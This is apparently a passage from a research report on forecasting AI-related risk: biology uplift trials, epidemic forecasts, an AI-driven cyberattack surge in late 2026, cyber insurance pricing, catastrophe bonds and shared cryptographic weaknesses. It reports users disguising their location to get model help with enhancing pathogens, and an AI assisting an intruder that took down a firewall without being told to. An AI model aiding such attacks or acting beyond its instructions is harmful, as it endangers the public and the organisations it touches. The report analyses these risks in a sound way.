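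Results are quite different for tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But skill at answering questions may not carry over even to planning an attack. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had people with minimal training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without an AI model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI, and confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks.

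The laboratory result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI. On one task, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to get a planning step right, but only 29 of them had used a plan that could have worked, often because the AI had given bad advice. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) went on to succeed, which had made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle, but the success rate among people with a workable plan could have been as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

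That makes the forecasters' latest expectations look cautious. After learning the trial's results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if researchers repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of the epidemic risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 people lowering their answer, 30 keeping it the same and nine raising it. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. At 50% success with AI, it would be 1.3%, close to the first panel's 1.25% for a world where half of non-experts could make influenza. This agreement is a better reason to take the conditional forecasts seriously than the virology test is, because both conditions describe what people can do rather than what a model can answer.

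A separate model, in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), gives results of a similar size. It covers only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. Righetti multiplied estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. If AI let an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. These estimates are far above those in the first table, mainly because Righetti allowed for epidemics that kill millions.

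His 90% range for the probability with the AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals his central estimate without the AI. Eleven reviewers gave medians of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it, but they had his report when they made their estimates, so their agreement only weakly confirms his.

### Attackers who respond to the safeguards

The experts expected the two safeguards to remove nearly all of the added risk. If we treat the medians as one person's answers, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk in the influenza scenario, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points, or 89%. The remaining 11% has to include the risk from both attackers whom the safeguards fail to stop and attackers who find another way.

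That leaves little room for substitution. If the safeguards blocked all of the added risk at first but a third of it later came back (the low end of the range for card fraud), the yearly probability would be about 0.6%. If nine-tenths came back (the high end), it would be almost 1.2%.

Would-be biological attackers may switch methods less often than card fraudsters, because someone who needs AI to make up for a lack of skill may have no other method. But they could look for a model or a supplier that the rules don't cover, and some users already disguise themselves. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, of people who hid their countries while asking its model for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins.

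A conditional forecast can account for attackers adapting, since an expert can consider what they would do after the safeguards came in. But her answer is a single number, which doesn't show how she reached it. One expert might say 0.4% because she thinks attackers would give up, and another might say 0.4% because she forgot that they could switch.

The institute could separate the two by also asking for the risk with both safeguards in place and an equally capable model free for anyone to download. If an expert's forecast then rose from 0.4% to 1%, that would show they think access to another model matters. Righetti's model includes one such reaction as an explicit assumption that readers can change. When AI makes the work easier, he doubles the share of science graduates who would attempt it each year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Nobody has data to confirm the doubling.

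### Checking a risk of 0.3% a year

If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will be almost no evidence about which forecast was right, because the chance of that outcome is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. It would take about 57 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by two to one, and about 200 years to reject the higher figure at the usual 5% significance level. AI and the defences against its misuse would have changed greatly long before then. An epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one, if investigators could agree that people had caused it.

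The conditional forecasts can also become impossible to check if governments act on them. If governments require the safeguards because of the 1.25% forecast, nobody will observe what would have happened without them.

Researchers can check individual links in the argument, such as when AI passes a test and how much it helps beginners. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 people who did best on 12 questions about the laboratory trial. This group's median forecast of the epidemic risk was 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards, about half the figures for the whole group. Selecting people this way resembles Cooke's performance weights, but the finding is only suggestive because the group was small and the questions were not about attackers.

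AI may soon make such forecasts much cheaper to produce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has several leading models estimate biological and other catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI improved faster or slower than expected. Alexander writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Weekly updates would at least have taken o3's virology score into account within days, though they would not shorten the two centuries needed to test the forecasts against outcomes.

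## Cyber insurance and catastrophe bonds in 2026

An insurer that sells a cyber policy risks its own money on a forecast of the coming year's claims. In 2026 the worldwide price of a given amount of cyber cover fell by about 5%, the fourth yearly fall in a row. By the autumn, security agencies and the firms that help hacking victims were reporting a sharp rise in attacks, much of which they attributed to AI. Prices depend on how much capital is competing for the business as well as on expected claims, and insurers set most of their 2026 prices before the attacks surged in October. Insurers may still have judged correctly that these attacks would cost them little.

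### More attacks, more reports or larger losses

On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Officials had seen software makers fix far more flaws than before, but had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

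The attackers were using frameworks that security testers had built to let AI agents probe a network (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the best known of these, Artex. The NCSC found that the frameworks worked faster and more cheaply than people, but exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect. The agency thought that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), describing a further advance. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

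Companies in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the year to March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). In the spring they reported fewer than 200 a month. The daily rate in October was about five times September's and at least eight times the spring rate. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the same figures, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools.

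These are counts of reports, which can rise faster than attacks. A company may not report an August break-in until October, and news of other breaches may prompt it to look for its own. One attack can also produce many reports. If hackers break into a contractor that stores data for 40 companies, all 40 may have to report it, and *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that such cases have become common. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. Attacks probably did increase when reports jumped fivefold within a month, but possibly by much less.

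A Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms had similar results, with some exceptions (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026).

| Firm | Incidents in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | more than twice its average for 2026 |
| Kroll | up 72% on October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | up 60% |
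| Rapid7 | up 41%, with severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | up 27% |
| Sophos | flat, with billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | flat |

Most of these firms sell help to victims, so they benefit if people believe that attacks are rising. Requests for help are also a worse measure than completed cases, because a victim turned away by one firm will call others, and each may count the call. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. GuidePoint Security's fivefold increase in calls from regular customers could therefore overstate the increase in attacks, although most of the firms that counted incidents they had worked on also saw large rises.

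Losses do not always rise as fast as attacks. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that GuidePoint handled 29 ransom negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18 in the same quarter of 2025. The share of clients who paid fell from half to 21%, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. That works out at nine payments totalling about $2.2 million in the 2025 quarter and six totalling about $1.9 million in the 2026 quarter, so the total ransom fell by about 11% even though the number of cases rose by 61%. The sample is tiny and leaves out the cost of lost business and repairs, which is usually larger than the ransom, but it shows how an insurer could misjudge losses by counting attacks.

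Even a very large theft may cost insurers little. In late October, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, equal to more than a third of a year's worldwide cyber premiums. Insurers bear only the insured part of that loss.

### The PHP flaws

The event in October that most resembled a modelled catastrophe caused much less damage than people feared. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Several European governments took websites offline, and many people expected attackers with AI tools to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes.

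SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The NCSC's statements in November suggest that mass exploitation did not soon follow, at least in Britain. On 3 November officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found, and on 24 November the agency said that the weaknesses behind the AI-assisted attacks were not new.

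Perhaps website owners installed the fixes in time, or perhaps attackers had easier ways in. In the first case, a cyber catastrophe model should assume fewer victims when a flaw and its fix are published together. In the second, attackers might turn to flaws like these once companies have closed the easier routes.

### What insurers charged

Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) estimates worldwide cyber premiums at $16.4 billion in 2026 and $17.1 billion in 2027. The table compares Swiss Re's price figures with those of three insurance brokers. Swiss Re's come from Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads*, Lockton's from Insurance Times, Marsh's from Carrier Management (2026) and Gallagher Re's from The Royal Gazette's *Cyber cat price plunges after capacity oversupply*.

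| Source | What it measures | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re | cyber insurance rates worldwide | 2025 | −13% |
| Swiss Re | cyber insurance rates worldwide | 2026 | −5% |
| Lockton | cyber premiums | 2025 | −11% |
| Marsh | cyber insurance prices worldwide | first quarter of 2026 | −5% |
| Gallagher Re | reinsurance against catastrophic cyber losses | renewals on 1 January 2026 | −32% |

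British companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion got larger rate reductions than the average, at 19%, and a Marsh broker told S&P Global that the market was "a bit of a bloodbath". Total premiums still grew because customers bought more cover. *New Report From Swiss Re Looks at Cyber & AI* (Walker, 2026) reports average growth of 5% a year since 2022. If premiums grow by 5% while rates fall by 5%, insurers are taking on about 10% more risk.

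Swiss Re's two figures imply that the same cover cost about 17% less in 2026 than in 2024. In an example with invented costs, an insurer collects $100 in premiums in 2024, pays $45 in claims and $30 in expenses, and keeps $25. In 2026 it collects $83 for the same cover. If claims are unchanged and expenses are still 30% of premiums, it keeps $13, and a 29% rise in claims would eliminate that profit. Many of the firms in the Reuters survey put the October rise in breaches at between 30% and 100%. If claims rose by as much and stayed at that level for a year, this insurer would lose money.

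S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, which uses data up to July 2026, considers two ways the market could develop. Insurers could raise prices gradually and stay profitable, or they could keep underpricing for another year or two, suffer losses, and then raise prices sharply, as they did in 2021. S&P considers the first more likely because American prices were falling more slowly.

### Why prices fell

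Surplus capital is the best-supported explanation for the lower prices, especially in reinsurance. Gallagher Re's index is adjusted for risk, so the 32% fall should mean that buyers paid about a third less for the same modelled risk. Gallagher Re attributes the fall to an oversupply of reinsurance, and Swiss Re also found that the supply of cyber insurance exceeded demand.

Insurers also had little reason to raise prices because of claims. In *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, Woods (2026) reports that the overall frequency of claims at the insurer Coalition was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025. The exception was business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into an employee's inbox and uses it for fraud. These claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and were still rising in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that AI is contributing, because it can write the messages, steal the passwords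 and search the inboxes, which used to take criminals a lot of time. SaferAI's models had predicted that damage would rise most for email fraud.

Swiss Re found that AI-related claims were still limited, but insurers may not recognise claims as AI-related. Allianz says that AI losses are often recorded as ordinary cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). This makes AI's contribution hard to measure, but insurers still pay these claims and count them in their totals. A stable total of cyber claims is therefore good evidence that AI had not greatly raised cyber insurers' losses by 2025, even if the claims were mislabelled. Lockton, however, reported a 20% rise in incidents in 2025, said that claims from earlier years were reducing profits, and thought prices were near the lowest level insurers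 could sustain.

Better defences probably helped too. S&P credits faster detection, insurers' security requirements and companies' own spending for the market's continued profits. If good practice stops nearly all AI-assisted attacks, as the NCSC believes, companies that had to improve their security to get insurance should suffer less than others. But insurers also dropped or repriced their riskiest customers, which lowers claims without improving anyone's security.

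Attackers have begun to change their methods in ways that could weaken this protection. Max Henderson, who leads incident response at Kroll, says that criminals no longer need to encrypt data to extort money and that AI has made extortion possible for people working alone (Hinton 2026, *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*). GuidePoint thinks that risk models based on how much effort an attack takes need revisiting. An insurer might charge a small company little because attacking it used to be hardly worth a criminal's time. If AI does most of the work of an attack, that reasoning fails, and claims from small companies will not reflect the change until after the attacks have happened.

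The figures do not reflect the autumn's attacks because insurers reprice slowly. Policies usually last a year, and claims can take months to develop. In the last ransomware wave, insurers raised prices sharply in 2020 and 2021 in response to earlier claims. Swiss Re published its 2026 figures around the start of September, before most of the reported surge. But by then insurers had known about Anthropic's Mythos models and their hacking ability for months. In October, Sellers (2026) found in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* that warnings about Mythos from the head of JPMorgan had not yet affected prices.

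This evidence suggests that most of the fall came from plentiful capital and stable claims up to 2025, neither of which required insurers to forecast AI's future effects.

Ordinary premiums would be a poor guide to catastrophe risk even if insurers did forecast it carefully. In the model comparison described earlier, Cyence puts the yearly chance of a $24 billion loss at 0.5% and CyberCube puts it at 2%. If AI doubled that chance, the expected loss would rise by $120 million a year on Cyence's figure and $480 million on CyberCube's, or 0.7% to 3% of worldwide premiums. A change that small would not be noticeable in a market where prices move by 5% or 13% a year for other reasons.

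### How a cyber catastrophe bond works

The price of a catastrophe bond depends much more directly on the chance of an extreme event. An insurer sets up a separate company, which sells the bond to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. Investors receive a coupon, which is the interest on those assets plus a payment from the insurer called the spread. If a specified event happens before the bond matures, the insurer takes some or all of the investors' money. Otherwise, investors get it back at maturity.

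A catastrophe bond's trigger is the condition that releases the money. It can be based on the insurer's own losses, the losses of the whole industry or a physical measurement. The last kind is called a parametric trigger. The reinsurer Hannover Re used one for Cumulus Re, a $35 million bond that pays after a major cloud outage. A bond with a parametric trigger can pay quickly because there is no need to wait for claims to be settled. But the payment may not match the loss. An outage slightly too short to meet the trigger could still leave Hannover Re with large claims.

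In a hypothetical catastrophe bond, investors put up $100 million and lose all of it if the industry's cyber losses reach $24 billion in a year. Their money is held in safe assets that earn 4%, and the insurer pays a spread of 8%, so the coupon is 12%. The interest and the spread are invented, but the probabilities come from Cyence and CyberCube.

| | Cyence | CyberCube | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
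| Yearly chance of the trigger | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25% |
| Expected loss a year | $0.5 million | $2 million | $1.25 million |
| Spread minus expected loss | $7.5 million | $6 million | $6.75 million |
| The same, if AI doubles the chance | $7 million | $4 million | $5.5 million |

An investor who gives both models equal weight expects to lose $1.25 million a year and receives $8 million a year for taking the risk. The remaining $6.75 million compensates the investor for the possibility that both models are wrong, for the chance of losing everything at once, and for having money tied up. S&P notes that cyber claims can develop slowly, so investors may wait a long time after an event to learn whether they will get their money back.

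An observer cannot tell from the 8% spread alone which probability investors believe. The spread could stay at 8% after AI doubled the risk if more investors competed for the bonds and accepted a smaller margin. It could also rise to 10% with no change in the expected loss if investors became less sure of the models.

The cyber bond market is too small to provide much evidence. By mid-July 2026, Cumulus Re was the only cyber bond issued that year, and cyber bonds made up 0.19% of the value of new catastrophe bonds. The insurer AXIS and the reinsurer Swiss Re had not renewed theirs. S&P attributes this mainly to cheap reinsurance, which left insurers with little need for bonds, rather than to weak investor demand.

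Investors could reasonably ignore much of the autumn's news. They prefer bonds that cover extreme single events, so thousands of extra email frauds would cost them nothing. In July the investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds could withstand the turmoil over Mythos (Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). That is plausible for a rise in ordinary attacks, but less reassuring if AI makes one very large attack more likely, which is what these bonds cover.

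### Which policies would pay

To forecast its losses from AI, an insurer also needs to know which of its policies cover them. In September 2026 Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published a study of the policy wordings that insurers had filed with American regulators. They sorted insurers into three groups, as Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes:

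- Some exclude AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, AIR's owner, introduced optional wording that removes injury and property damage caused by generative AI from liability policies. The insurer Berkley filed a far broader exclusion, which would even bar a claim over an executive's exaggerated statements about the company's AI.
- Some cover particular AI losses explicitly. Munich Re insures companies against AI that performs badly or produces harmful content, and Coalition covers fraudulent payments that result from deepfakes.
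- Most do neither. Romanosky and Robinson inferred the size of this group by elimination, and they had no data on how many insurers had adopted Verisk's wording.

If a policy does not mention a risk, the customer has a chance of being paid, but a dispute is more likely. Insurers faced this problem after NotPetya, when customers claimed on property policies that did not mention cyberattacks. Moody's warned in September 2026 that cyber losses were again gradually spreading into property and casualty policies whose prices did not allow for them (Recamara, 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*).

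The exclusions mostly concern companies' own use of AI. An AI-assisted hack usually remains an ordinary cyber claim, and Swiss Re found that standard cyber policies may already cover many incidents involving AI. The insurer HSB argues for keeping it that way because "you can't really separate them" (Snape, 2026, *You can't really separate them*). An insurer that excluded AI-assisted attacks would have to prove that the hacker had used AI, which would be at least as hard as proving that a government was behind an attack.

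RAND also examined 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 60% of which concerned copyright or training data, and 713 publicly reported incidents, 84% of which involved misinformation or deepfakes. These records are of little use for estimating how often AI agents will break into insured companies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a Geneva Association finding that generative AI fails to meet three of the nine standard criteria for insurability and has difficulty meeting five more.

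CyberCube has tried to organise the problem in a framework it calls *Machine State of Mind*. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, describes its six families of events:

1. Legal claims over how a company built its AI or handled data.
2. Bad information that a person then acts on.
3. Bad decisions that the AI makes itself.
4. Injury or physical damage.
5. Attacks and frauds that use AI as a weapon.
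6. Failures at a supplier, such as the maker of a model that thousands of companies use.

CyberCube provides a grid of the six families against eleven types of policy and leaves all 66 squares blank for each insurer to mark as covered, excluded or unclear. A completed grid would show an insurer which of its policies a single event could hit together, but not how often to expect such an event.

The framework also casts doubt on the distinction between attacks and accidents that cyber policies rely on. In June 2026, an AI helping an intruder at an Australian energy company knocked out a firewall, although the intruder wanted only access and nobody had told the AI to cause an outage. Such an event is hard to classify in a catalogue that lists attacks and accidents separately.

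Cyber modellers also lack good data on how companies use AI. An external scan can detect that a company uses a certain AI model but not what for, and CyberCube expects companies' answers to questionnaires to be out of date or wrong. Modellers already lack information about small companies' software, and information about those companies' use of AI is harder to get.

### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

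On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

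Many of an insurer's customers share this risk, and it has no claims history. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer will pay about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and nearly always between 70 and 130. If one broken algorithm would cause all the losses, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Signing up more customers makes unrelated losses more predictable, but it makes the loss from a shared cause larger.

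The insurer also has no good way to choose the 1%. It cannot derive the figure from past claims, and outside experts cannot judge how hard the weaknesses are to exploit without knowing which algorithms have them. The insurer can only estimate how likely criminals or a hostile state are to find the same weaknesses before companies replace the algorithms. If these attackers have a 10% chance of finding them each year, that likelihood is 10% if replacement takes one year and 27% if it takes three.

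The announcement itself may have changed those odds. It gave companies a reason to hurry, but attackers also learned from it that there was something to find and that AI could find it. An insurer that had estimated the risk on 4 December would have had to redo its estimate the next day.

Swiss Re and the London School of Economics conclude that "extreme cyber accumulation" is by definition more than private insurers can bear (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). They recommend sharing such losses among insurers, investors in instruments such as catastrophe bonds, and governments. The United States already shares terrorism losses with insurers under TRIA. A similar scheme for cyber losses could start paying claims without an accurate estimate of how likely the losses were, but the government would still have to decide what to charge for the cover.
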